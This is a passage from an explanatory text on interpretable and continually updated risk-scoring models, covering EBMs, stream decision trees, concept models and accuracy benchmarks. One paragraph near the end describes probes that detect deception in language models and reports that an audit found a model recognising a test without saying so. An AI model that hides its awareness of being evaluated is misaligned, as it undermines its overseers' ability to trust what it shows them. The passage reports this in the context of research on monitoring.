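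Training an EBM may take thousands of trees, but the finished model is a set of tables with a number for each band, so maintainers can edit it by hand. Suppose staff at the agency enter an income of 0 when they don't know the income, and the income curve has a spike of +0.9 in the lowest band, next to a value of +0.3. A maintainer who changes 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the log-odds of every claim in that band by 0.6 and doesn't affect any other claim. The edit could still be a mistake, because claims with a missing income may really be riskier, in which case the spike was useful.

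Retraining on data with the same recording habit will bring the spike back unless the maintainer repeats the edit. Retraining can also undo an edit less visibly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) sets out the full boosting procedure, in which each step fits one curve to what the others leave unexplained. If the maintainer flattens one curve and retrains the rest, correlated features can therefore take over its effect. If the Dutch model had been an EBM, setting the citizenship curve to zero and retraining would probably have made the curve for the age of the citizen service number steeper.

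A monotonic constraint lasts longer than an edit because it is part of the training. It forces a curve to go in only one direction, so that a higher income, for example, never raises the score if everything else stays the same. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that popular boosted-tree programs can enforce such constraints while they build the trees, and that credit modellers increasingly use them. If the curve is stepped, the maintainer can also apply the constraint after training by averaging neighbouring bands that break it. If five income bands have the values +0.6, +0.2, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, the second and third are in the wrong order, and both become +0.3 if they contain equal numbers of claims.

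This constraint removes small bumps that would otherwise come and go between versions, but it can also hide a real change. If a benefit reform made mistakes most common among people with middle incomes, the constrained curve would flatten where the new peak should be. A maintainer who also trains an unconstrained model and plots its curve would see the peak.

Comparing the curves of two versions takes some care even without edits or constraints. The program may set new bands when the data change, so the maintainer has to fix the bands or compare the curves at the same values. The height of a curve can also mislead because, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* points out, adding any amount to a curve and subtracting it from the starting value leaves every score unchanged. Programs therefore usually shift each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero.

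In the first version of the agency's model, several address changes add 1.2 to a claimant's score. If 10% of claimants have moved that often, the shifted curve is +1.08 for them and −0.12 for everyone else. If their share rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the values become +0.84 and −0.36. The gap is still 1.2 and every score stays the same, even though address changes appear to matter less on a graph. Maintainers should therefore compare the gaps between bands.

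Versions also differ by chance because the subsamples are random. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a modified boosting procedure converge to a fixed point as the number of rounds grows. Two long training runs with the same data and settings would then produce nearly the same predictions, so the maintainer could attribute a larger difference between versions to the data.

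An EBM normally learns in batches. For continuous learning, developers can build each curve from a fixed set of simple functions and learn only a weight for each function, which turns the additive model back into a regression. *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (2024) proposes additive models of this kind, and the algorithm in *Online Distributional Regression* can update them. The weights can swing as a scorecard's can, so the maintainer should look at the whole curve rather than its individual weights.

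Other designs allow a feature to have several curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes a model in which each curve applies to a region defined by the other features. Income could then have one curve for claimants with a partner and another for those without. Each curve is as easy to read as a single curve would be, but it is fitted to fewer cases, and an update that redraws the regions can move a claimant from one curve to another.

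### Trees that grow as cases arrive

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether income changed recently and then whether the claim is new. Each series ends in a leaf, which holds the score for the cases that reach it. An ordinary training program looks at all the past cases before it chooses a question, but a program that learns from a stream has to decide when it has seen enough cases to choose one.

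Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, published a solution in 2000 that became known as the Hoeffding tree. It begins as a single leaf. For every checked case that arrives at a leaf, the program counts which feature values went with which outcome. From these counts it calculates each feature's information gain, which is how much knowing the feature would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. It splits the leaf on the best feature once that feature's lead over the second best is larger than

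ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In this formula, n is the number of cases seen at the leaf, δ is the accepted chance of choosing wrongly, and R is the range of the measure, which is 1 bit when there are two possible outcomes. As n grows, ε shrinks, so a small lead is eventually enough.

Suppose that at the agency a recent income change has a gain of 0.12 bits and several address changes have a gain of 0.04, a lead of 0.08. The documentation for *skmultiflow.trees.HoeffdingAdaptiveTreeClassifier*, in the software library scikit-multiflow, lists defaults of one test every 200 cases and a δ of one in ten million. After 1,200 claims, ε is 0.082, which is more than the lead, so the program does not split the leaf. After 1,400 claims, ε has fallen to 0.076, and the program splits the leaf on income changes. Another library, CapyMOA, has a default δ of one in a thousand, which would allow the same split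 after 600 claims. Maintainers who accept the defaults are therefore deciding how quickly their model changes, perhaps without knowing it.

When two features are almost equally good, the program would have to wait a very long time to choose between them. Domingos and Hulten therefore added a tie rule, under which the program splits on the current leader once ε falls below a threshold. With scikit-multiflow's threshold of 0.05, this happens after 3,400 claims. Ties may be common in risk models because bad outcomes are rare. If 5% of claims are incorrect, the total uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and one feature's lead over another is correspondingly small. The tree may then split on address changes just because that feature happened to be ahead at the 3,400th claim.

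Whether an organisation can use such a tree depends on how quickly it collects labels. Toeslagen made more than 360 childcare checks a month, so it would have needed nearly four months of labels for the first split. The new leaves would then have had to share the later labels. Domingos and Hulten had in mind banks and retailers with millions of records a day.

Researchers have also criticised the test itself. Manapragada, Webb and Salehi (2018), in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree*, note that it limits the risk that the winner is worse than the runner-up, but not the risk that some third feature is better than both. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MIST*, replace it with a test based on a different inequality and a different measure of how mixed a leaf is. They designed it for streams in which new kinds of outcome keep appearing, because ε in the old test grows with the number of outcomes.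 The new test is very cautious. With three yes-or-no features, the same δ of one in ten million and a lead of 0.08 on its own measure, it would need about 90,000 claims.

The original Hoeffding tree never removes a question. This makes its history easy to read, because each version contains all of the previous one and adds questions only at the leaves. But a question that made sense before a reform stays in the tree permanently, and the tree can grow until nobody can follow it. New leaves also start without counts, so their first scores are unreliable. Pham and colleagues reduce this problem by passing the parent's statistics to the new leaves.

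Manapragada and colleagues designed a tree that corrects itself. It splits as soon as the best feature is clearly better than no split, and keeps testing the questions it has already chosen. If another feature beats the current one by more than ε, the program deletes the question and the whole branch below it, then adds new leaves with counts of zero. On most of the largest public datasets they tried, this tree predicted better than the original.

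The replacement makes it harder for the maintainer to compare versions. Suppose the agency's tree has twenty leaves and first splits claims by income changes. In June, address changes become the better first split by more than ε, so the program replaces the whole tree with that one split and its two leaves. The maintainer can explain why the program replaced the tree. But a claimant whose May score came from a leaf for new claims with a changed income and no partner now shares a leaf with everyone who has moved several times. No new leaf corresponds to her old one, so the maintainer can compare the versions only by running both on the same claims, which requires a saved copy of the May tree.

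*Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) describes an older approach that is easier to supervise. When a question in the tree no longer looks best, the program grows an alternative branch alongside the existing one and may later swap them. Maintainers could compare the two branches before any swap.

Recent work has focused on when to split. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, combine regular tests with detectors that react when a leaf's error rate or mix of outcomes changes. A split triggered by a detector is easier to explain, because the maintainer can look for what happened when the errors increased. However, Assis and colleagues designed their trees for ensembles, the most accurate methods for such streams. In the adaptive random forest, a well-known ensemble,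 each tree has one detector that starts training a replacement at the first warning of drift and another that swaps it in when drift is confirmed. The trees vote, and the more accurate ones get more weight. A person might be able to read each tree but not follow all the votes and replacements.

The Dynamic Model Tree of Haug and colleagues attaches a reason to every change of structure. Each leaf contains a small regression, and the program measures the gain from a split as

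gain = penalty of the leaf − penalty of the left half − penalty of the right half

If a leaf's claims have a total penalty of 210 and splitting the leaf would create two groups with penalties of 120 and 75, the gain is 15, and the maintainer can record that figure with the date of the split. The program also removes a branch when a simpler one does equally well. In Haug and colleagues' experiments, this tree needed far fewer splits than earlier stream trees and often predicted better, especially under drift. They measured readability by model size and did not test whether people understood the changes. The small regressions shift with every new batch of cases, so correlated features can make their weights swing too.

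### Tree of Concepts: fixed rules with a network behind them

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates which concepts from a named list apply to a case, and a second, usually simpler, part predicts the outcome from those concepts. *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues) reports that most work on updating such models assumes either one list of concepts for all stages of training or a separate list for each. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one list throughout, taken from a decision tree so that nobody has to label concepts by hand.

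They train a small tree on early data and then freeze it. The tree asks at most four questions in a row, so it has no more than 16 leaves. Each leaf is a concept with a plain definition, such as "over 65, with low blood pressure and no earlier admission" (an invented example). A neural network, the concept predictor, receives the raw features and gives each leaf a probability. A linear layer called the label head turns these into a prediction of the outcome, so its weights fit in a small table. In training, the program minimises

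loss = concept loss + λ × label loss

The concept loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to the leaf that the frozen tree would choose, and the label loss penalises wrong predictions of the outcome. In the main experiments λ was 1. An update can change the network and the label head but not the tree. Each training batch is half new cases and half old ones from a store called the replay buffer, to prevent the model from forgetting.

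Cho and colleagues divided each dataset into slices and trained the models on one slice after another. They sliced the heart disease and diabetes data by age group. For MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, they predicted death in hospital and sliced the data once by year of admission and once by age. They scored heart disease and MIMIC-III by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Diabetes has three possible outcomes, so they scored it by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare outcomes as much as common ones. The comparison models were a decision tree, XGBoost (a program for boosted trees) and FT-Transformer (a neural network for tables). The first table gives the average scores on earlier slices, with standard errors.

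| Earlier slices | Heart disease | Diabetes | MIMIC-III by year | MIMIC-III by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| Tree of Concepts, no replay | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | not reported |
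| Decision tree, replay | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| XGBoost, replay | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| FT-Transformer, replay | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

On the slice they had just learned from, the models scored as follows.

| Current slice | Heart disease | Diabetes | MIMIC-III by year | MIMIC-III by age |
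|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Tree of Concepts, no replay | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | not reported |
| Decision tree, replay | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
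| XGBoost, replay | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| FT-Transformer, replay | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.03 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 |

Tree of Concepts has the highest average on earlier slices in all four settings, but its lead over XGBoost with replay is small. On heart disease, the difference between 0.80 and 0.78 is within the error. The largest lead, 0.59 against 0.55 on diabetes, is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. Tree of Concepts probably did about as well as XGBoost with replay, which would still be a good result for a readable model.

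Tree of Concepts retains its performance on earlier slices largely because it replays stored cases, not because its tree is frozen. Without replay, it did worse on those slices than XGBoost without replay in every setting with figures for both, and the gap was wide on MIMIC-III by year (0.57 against 0.72). For MIMIC-III, the replay buffer held up to 8,192 patients' records, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules may not allow a hospital to keep them for this purpose.

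The heart disease experiment provides little evidence about the vocabulary. It had 180 training patients, and each leaf of the tree had to contain at least 50, so even a tree trained on all of them could have had only three leaves. According to the experimental settings, the tree was trained on the first slice, here patients under 35, and it would have needed at least 100 of them to split even once.

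Cho and colleagues also found that the leaf the network rated most probable matched the tree's choice in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset. For MIMIC-III by year, agreement was 84% ± 2, so about 1,600 of the 10,000 test patients would have received an explanation based on a rule that did not describe them. When the network was more than 80% confident, its choice differed from the tree's in under 8% of cases. In the ablation tests, removing the concept loss reduced agreement from 89% ± 2 to 60% ± 4. A maintainer can at least detect these mismatches by running the frozen tree on the same patient.

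Leakage is harder to detect. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as extra information that a network encodes in its concept values to improve its predictions, which obscures the model's reasoning. Suppose two claimants both belong in the leaf for new claims with several address changes, but the network assigns that leaf a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.80 for the other. The label head can then give them different risk scores. If the network has learned to lower the probability for people with a recent citizen service number, the explanation will include only new claims and address changes, even though the score also depends on immigration.

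*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage makes models less interpretable. It examines a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, and finds that, by the usual measures, the model used its named concepts in much the same way as a model without leakage. It also argues that many complaints about leakage are too vague to refute. A maintainer can test the complaint for Tree of Concepts, though, by checking whether all cases in the same leaf have the same score, as they must if the rules fully explain the scores.

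If the network always gave the tree's leaf a probability of 1, the model would be a small decision tree with adjustable scores in its leaves, and the network would be unnecessary. Any advantage over such a tree must therefore come from cases where the network departs from the tree's rules. Cho and colleagues report that performance changed little when they replaced the network's concepts with the tree's own. If that comparison used the network's full probabilities, an agency could leave out the network, update only the leaf scores and lose little accuracy. If it used only the most probable leaf, it does not measure what leakage contributes. Cho and colleagues also mention a stricter option that passes only the most probable leaf to the label head. This prevents leakage through the probabilities, so the only departures left to find are cases where the network chooses the wrong leaf.

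Frozen rules can also go out of date. When France began to prefill income declarations, a leaf defined by changes in declared income would have kept its literal meaning but might no longer have picked out people who make mistakes. The label head can lower the weight of such a leaf, but it cannot replace the leaf's condition with a more useful one. Likewise, a tree trained only on patients under 35 cannot separate a 50-year-old from an 80-year-old by age. When Cho and colleagues replaced the vocabulary by training a new tree for each slice, the score on earlier heart disease slices fell from 0.80 ± 0.02 to 0.73 ± 0.03, and agreement with the rules fell to 69% ± 4. Their method does not include a way to decide when replacement has become necessary. They also have not tested whether clinicians find the rules easier to understand.

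### What an update can change in each design

| Design | An update can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or scorecard | The starting value and the weights | The features and their bands |
| EBM | The curves, and also the bands and pairs unless maintainers fix them | The additive form and any monotonic constraints |
| Original Hoeffding tree | The scores in the leaves, and new questions below them | Every question already in the tree |
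| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | Any question and the whole branch below it | The features and the test for replacing a question |
| Dynamic Model Tree | The regressions in the tree and any branch | The rule that a new split must not raise the penalty |
| Tree of Concepts | The network and the label head | The rules that define the concepts |

Maintainers can keep more of a model constant than its design requires. An agency that gets a few hundred labels a month has little use for a tree that needs over a thousand labels to choose one question. It would do better with a scorecard or an EBM that it retrains in batches, using the same features and bands each time so that only the numbers in the model's table change between versions. A card company with millions of labelled payments could use a stream tree if it saves a copy before the program replaces a branch.

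## What interpretability costs in accuracy

An agency that chooses a scorecard or an EBM so that its staff can read the model may give up some accuracy. If so, honest claimants face more needless checks, and more incorrect claims get through. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this loss of accuracy exists and how large it is.

### The case for opaque models, and Rudin's reply

FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide from a US research centre that studies technology in lending, sets out the case for complex credit models. A more accurate model approves more people who will repay and fewer who won't. A developer can keep a model readable by limiting its features or allowing only monotonic relationships, but this may reduce its performance. The developer can instead build a complex model and add post-hoc explanations. FinRegLab has doubts about these explanations because they simplify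 the model and depend on the comparison chosen. For example, a low income might explain a refusal when the applicant is compared with the average approved borrower, but not when compared with the average applicant.

Fraud teams need accurate alerts and reasons for them. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) divides a bank's fraud work into raising alerts, investigating them, acting against suspects and monitoring how fraud changes. Alerts have to be fast and accurate, and a program usually raises them. People do most of the other work, and they need to know why a transaction looked suspicious. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues also warn that "accurate" can mean very little when fraud is rare. If 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never raises an alert is right 97% of the time.

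The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known opponent of opaque models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation is in effect a second model, and if it always matched the opaque one, the developer could use it instead. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong, and a claimant who reads her explanation can't tell whether her case is one of these.

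Rudin also holds that opaque models have little or no advantage on tabular data with meaningful features, so developers gain little by accepting this problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, questions whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. A developer who hasn't tried doesn't know how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose.

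A recent experiment at least partly supports her view of post-hoc explanations. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied two popular methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, to an EBM as if it were opaque. They could then check the results against the EBM's own tables, which show exactly how much each feature matters. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP put about 94% of pairs of features in the right order of importance. LIME got about 81% right regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. This is a hard test for LIME, whose developers meant it to explain single predictions, not to rank features for a whole population.

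### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. Let F be all the models a developer is willing to consider, L(f) the average penalty of model f on the data, and f* the model in F with the lowest penalty. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model whose average penalty is within ε of the best model's. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, and choosing that model raises the average penalty by at most ε. If the set is small, it may contain no readable model, in which case choosing a readable model raises the average penalty by more than ε.

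The size of the set depends on the data. If the features are only weakly related to the outcome, no rule can be very accurate, and many different rules are about equally accurate. A shortage of labels has a similar effect in practice, because the maintainer can't tell which model is better. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 400 checked claims, and the first is right on 22 of them and the second on 18. The first model leads by one percentage point in accuracy. But if a coin toss had decided which model was right on each of the 40 claims, one model would have led by at least that much 64% of the time.

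This argument makes a good readable model likely, but it doesn't guarantee one, and somebody still has to find it. It also implies a problem for self-learning models, because training returns whichever model in the set has the lowest penalty on the current data, even if that model works quite differently from the previous version. Suppose model A has a penalty of 0.1800 in January and model B has 0.1803, so the agency uses A. In February, with a few new claims, A has 0.1807 and B has 0.1805, so the training program switches to B.

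Suppose also that each model selects 500 of 10,000 claims, and that 150 of each 500 are incorrect, but only 300 claims are on both lists. The February update then replaces 200 of the selected claimants with 200 others, while the share of checks that find an error stays at 30%. A maintainer who watches only that share will not notice the change. Like these two models, the two scorecards that divided the same total differently between address changes and landlords belonged to the same Rashomon set.

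Readable models can jump like this too, but a maintainer can see the jump by comparing weights or curves. With enough data, the jumps may be small. Bin Tareaf and colleagues fitted separate EBMs to the 2022 and 2023 editions of a health survey, each with more than 400,000 respondents, and the two sets of curves agreed within their margins of error. An agency that gets a few hundred labels a month can't count on its jumps being that small.

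### What recent benchmarks found

One of the broadest recent comparisons of model types also uses the 2022 survey. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained models to identify which of 442,067 American respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack (5.7% had). The models were identifying existing cases, which may be easier than predicting new ones. The ten models included logistic regression, an EBM, a neural network, three programs for boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and two tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance to work with tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with their outcomes, and it predicts the outcome of a new case without further training.

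With 37 features, all ten models had an AUROC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, the stronger foundation model, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a shortfall of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure for rare outcomes, because it penalises false alarms near the top of the ranking. On that measure the EBM scored 0.263 and CatBoost 0.266.

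Other choices mattered much more than the type of model. The full survey data included two further features, a diagnosis of angina and a chest scan, which often reflect heart disease that doctors have already found. With these features every model scored about 0.05 higher, but a screening programme would gain nothing from the improvement. This is target leakage, the use of features that are consequences of the outcome. A benefit agency would have the same problem if it trained a model on the number of letters in a claimant's file and officials sent most of those letters after finding an error. Adding artificial heart attack cases to balance the data, a common practice in this field, lowered the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.809, a loss more than thirty times the gap between CatBoost and the EBM.

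The models were equally accurate but did not give each person the same score. The EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Some of this difference may be one of scale, because the researchers gave rare cases extra weight when training the EBM and the trees, which inflated those models' probabilities. The rest is consistent with a large Rashomon set, in which models rank people equally well overall but disagree about individuals.

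The maintainer can update a foundation model such as TabICL by giving it a newer table of past cases, so there are no new task-specific weights to compare with the old ones. TabICL was also slow, taking 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, whereas the EBM took a tenth of a second.

A single survey isn't enough to establish that readable models lose little accuracy everywhere. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six models on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit, health and marketing. RuleFit takes rules from an ensemble of trees and adds up their weights. The two IAIML models are Krishnamoorthy's own and combine a limited number of short patterns. The last column gives the number of parts a reviewer would have to inspect in each model, such as tree leaves or table cells.

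| Model | Mean AUROC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 134 |

The EBM is as accurate as the boosted trees, but it has more parts than XGBoost. The models with fewer than 150 parts score about 0.01 lower. On these datasets, the additive form barely reduced accuracy, and the loss came from keeping the model short. The EBM is easier to read than its number of parts suggests, because a hundred neighbouring cells may form one smooth curve that a person can see at a glance. But an agency that wants its whole model on one page will probably lose some accuracy.

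With very little data, a short model may even perform better. On three medical datasets with between 155 and 768 patients, the better of the two IAIML models beat all the others by 0.005 to 0.010. This result is plausible because simple models are less likely to learn chance patterns in a small sample. However, Krishnamoorthy designed both IAIML models and chose the better one for each dataset after seeing the results, which favours them.

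Neither the table nor the heart attack study tests whether people understand the models. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting parts is only a rough substitute for timing people as they use a model. An agency could test understanding itself by asking its staff to predict the model's scores for a few claims, or to find an error that a colleague had deliberately put in the model. Without such a test, the agency knows roughly how much accuracy it loses but not how much better its staff understand the model.

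An average over 24 datasets is also a poor guide to any one agency's data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared interpretable models on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for formulas were consistently among the best at predicting numbers. But the study found no stable ranking on the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which most risk models predict. Properties of the data, such as its size or how unevenly the outcomes were divided, didn't reliably predict the best model either. A developer therefore has to try several models on the agency's own cases. The study compared only interpretable models, so it can't show how much accuracy an opaque model would have gained.

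These benchmarks give every model the same table of features, so they don't test one possible advantage of opaque models. A neural network that reads a borrower's raw transactions might find useful quantities that nobody had thought to put in the table. FinRegLab gives the example of how much a person's disposable income varies from month to month. But once a developer knows that this quantity is useful, she can calculate it and add it to a scorecard. An opaque model may therefore be useful as a research tool even if the agency never uses it to score anyone.

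### Tests for a model that changes

Krishnamoorthy used cross-validation, the usual method for such comparisons. It divides the cases at random into several parts, trains a model on all but one and tests it on the part left out. If the cases come from a single year, a model may learn from December claims and then predict claims from March, which is impossible for a model in actual use. The method also gives higher scores to models that learn short-lived patterns. If a gang files forty false claims with similar details in March, a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test, and a flexible model scores better by learning a pattern that may be useless by May.

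This could overstate the accuracy advantage of opaque models, but it might also understate it. A scorecard with fixed bands may be slow to reflect a new kind of fraud that a flexible model would learn after one update. Only testing the models on data in time order can show which effect is larger.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran one such test. They trained their models on the 2022 survey, using 34 features that were also available in 2023, and chose thresholds to catch at least 85% of heart attack cases. They then applied the same models and thresholds to 430,755 respondents from 2023, of whom 5.44%, or 544 in every 10,000, had been diagnosed with a heart attack. The last two columns give the published error rates as numbers of people.

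| Model | AUROC 2022 | AUROC 2023 | Cases missed per 10,000 people | People wrongly flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8389 | 0.8378 | 76 | 3,300 |
| EBM | 0.8411 | 0.8395 | 77 | 3,253 |
| Neural network | 0.8410 | 0.8401 | 76 | 3,262 |
| XGBoost | 0.8413 | 0.8400 | 77 | 3,224 |
| CatBoost | 0.8423 | 0.8410 | 77 | 3,206 |
| TabICL | 0.8420 | 0.8411 | 78 | 3,196 |

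CatBoost's model correctly clears 66.1% of the 9,456 people without a diagnosis and wrongly flags the rest, about 3,206 people. The EBM clears 65.6% and wrongly flags about 3,253, which is 47 more. The published rates are rounded to three decimal places, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 38 to 57. Each model misses about 77 cases.

A gap of 47 people in 10,000 does little harm if a nurse telephones them, but it matters if an agency stops their money for months, as Toeslagen could. Still, every model in the table wrongly flags about a third of healthy respondents, because the researchers chose a threshold that misses few cases. An agency that wants fewer needless checks would probably achieve more by reconsidering its threshold than by replacing an EBM with CatBoost.

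At the same threshold, the EBM found 89.0% of men's heart attacks in the 2022 data but 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap. The researchers almost closed the gap in the EBM by editing its curves and adjusting its starting value for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked for XGBoost, so the repair did not require a readable model. Readability did let the researchers see that other features carried much of the same information as sex, which is why deleting sex from the model would have left about a third of the gap.

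Every model's AUROC fell by 0.0009 to 0.0016 from one year to the next. The EBM lost the most and TabICL among the least, but these differences are tiny. The test of drift was also mild, since the two surveys were a year apart and used the same questions in the same country. A benefit reform or a pandemic could change the order of the models. The LendingClub models still ranked borrowers about as well after three years, which is mildly reassuring because a maintainer can recalibrate probabilities that have gone wrong.

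Both tests froze the models, whereas a self-learning model would have kept updating. A better test would train each model on the labels available at the end of January, score February's claims, update the model with the labels that arrived during February, score March's claims, and so on. No model would learn from a label before officials had recorded it. Tree of Concepts did about as well as XGBoost when Cho and colleagues updated both year by year, but they tested each version on years it had already learned from, not on the following year.

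Even a test in the right order doesn't account for maintenance. Suppose an opaque model finds 310 incorrect claims a month and a readable one finds 300. Then a software fault starts to miscount address changes, and each model finds 60 fewer incorrect claims a month until someone repairs it. If maintainers notice the fault after one month in the readable model and after four months in the opaque one, the readable model finds 3,540 incorrect claims over the year and the opaque one 3,480, even though the readable model was less accurate in the original test.

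These numbers are invented, and the benchmarks did not measure how quickly maintainers find faults. An automatic check on the incoming data might catch this fault equally fast for both models, in which case the opaque model would keep its lead. Rudin's argument would be much stronger with evidence that people repair readable models sooner.

### Where the cost is larger

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to tables whose columns mean something to a person. A pixel or a single word means much less on its own. Suppose one claimant writes "my son moved out before my mother moved in" and another writes "my mother moved out before my son moved in". The letters describe different households, which may be entitled to different benefits. But they contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so an additive model that uses only these features must give both letters the same score.

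Sequences of three words would separate the letters, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pixel pairs, far too many for anyone to inspect, and most objects can't be recognised from pairs anyway. Neural networks can learn the larger combinations, so giving up these networks reduces accuracy far more for text and images than for a table of incomes and addresses.

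Tables can also contain complicated combinations of features. Krishnamoorthy included an artificial dataset in which the outcome depended on whether the number of certain features present was odd or even, so no single feature or pair helped predict it. The EBM could not have solved it, because it uses only single features and pairs. But the boosted trees, which can represent larger combinations, did no better than chance either. An opaque model gains from its flexibility only if training finds the pattern.

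For text, an agency could have a language model read each letter and fill in a few named facts, such as "a child has left the household", and then use a scorecard to score those facts. Officials could check each fact against the letter, even though they couldn't follow how the language model had found it. The agency would lose any useful information missing from its list of facts, as it would with a concept bottleneck model.

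Developers also build risk classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for example to detect deception. The simplest is a linear probe. To build one, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains, a researcher records the activity of a model's artificial neurons while it processes texts about some concept and averages the results to get a direction. The probe then measures how far the activity for a new text points that way. Like a scorecard, it is a weighted sum, but its features are the activity of neurons rather than facts such as income, so its weights don't give a claimant or an official a usable reason. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe such activity in words and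 another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity, because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning could then miss problems.

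## Explaining a model that keeps changing

When a model is too big to read, its maintainers need post-hoc explanations. Researchers designed most of the common explanation methods for models that stay the same. The maintainers of a self-learning model also have to keep the explanation up to date and explain how each version differs from the one before.

### Explaining one version

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature. A program first measures the model's average error on claims with known outcomes. It then shuffles the values of one feature, such as address history, so that each claimant gets another claimant's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance. If the model doesn't use address history, shuffling it leaves the error unchanged, so its importance is zero.

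These figures rank the features, but they do not add up to a meaningful total. Shapley values do. They come from game theory, where they divide what a team has earned among its members. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of the features of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

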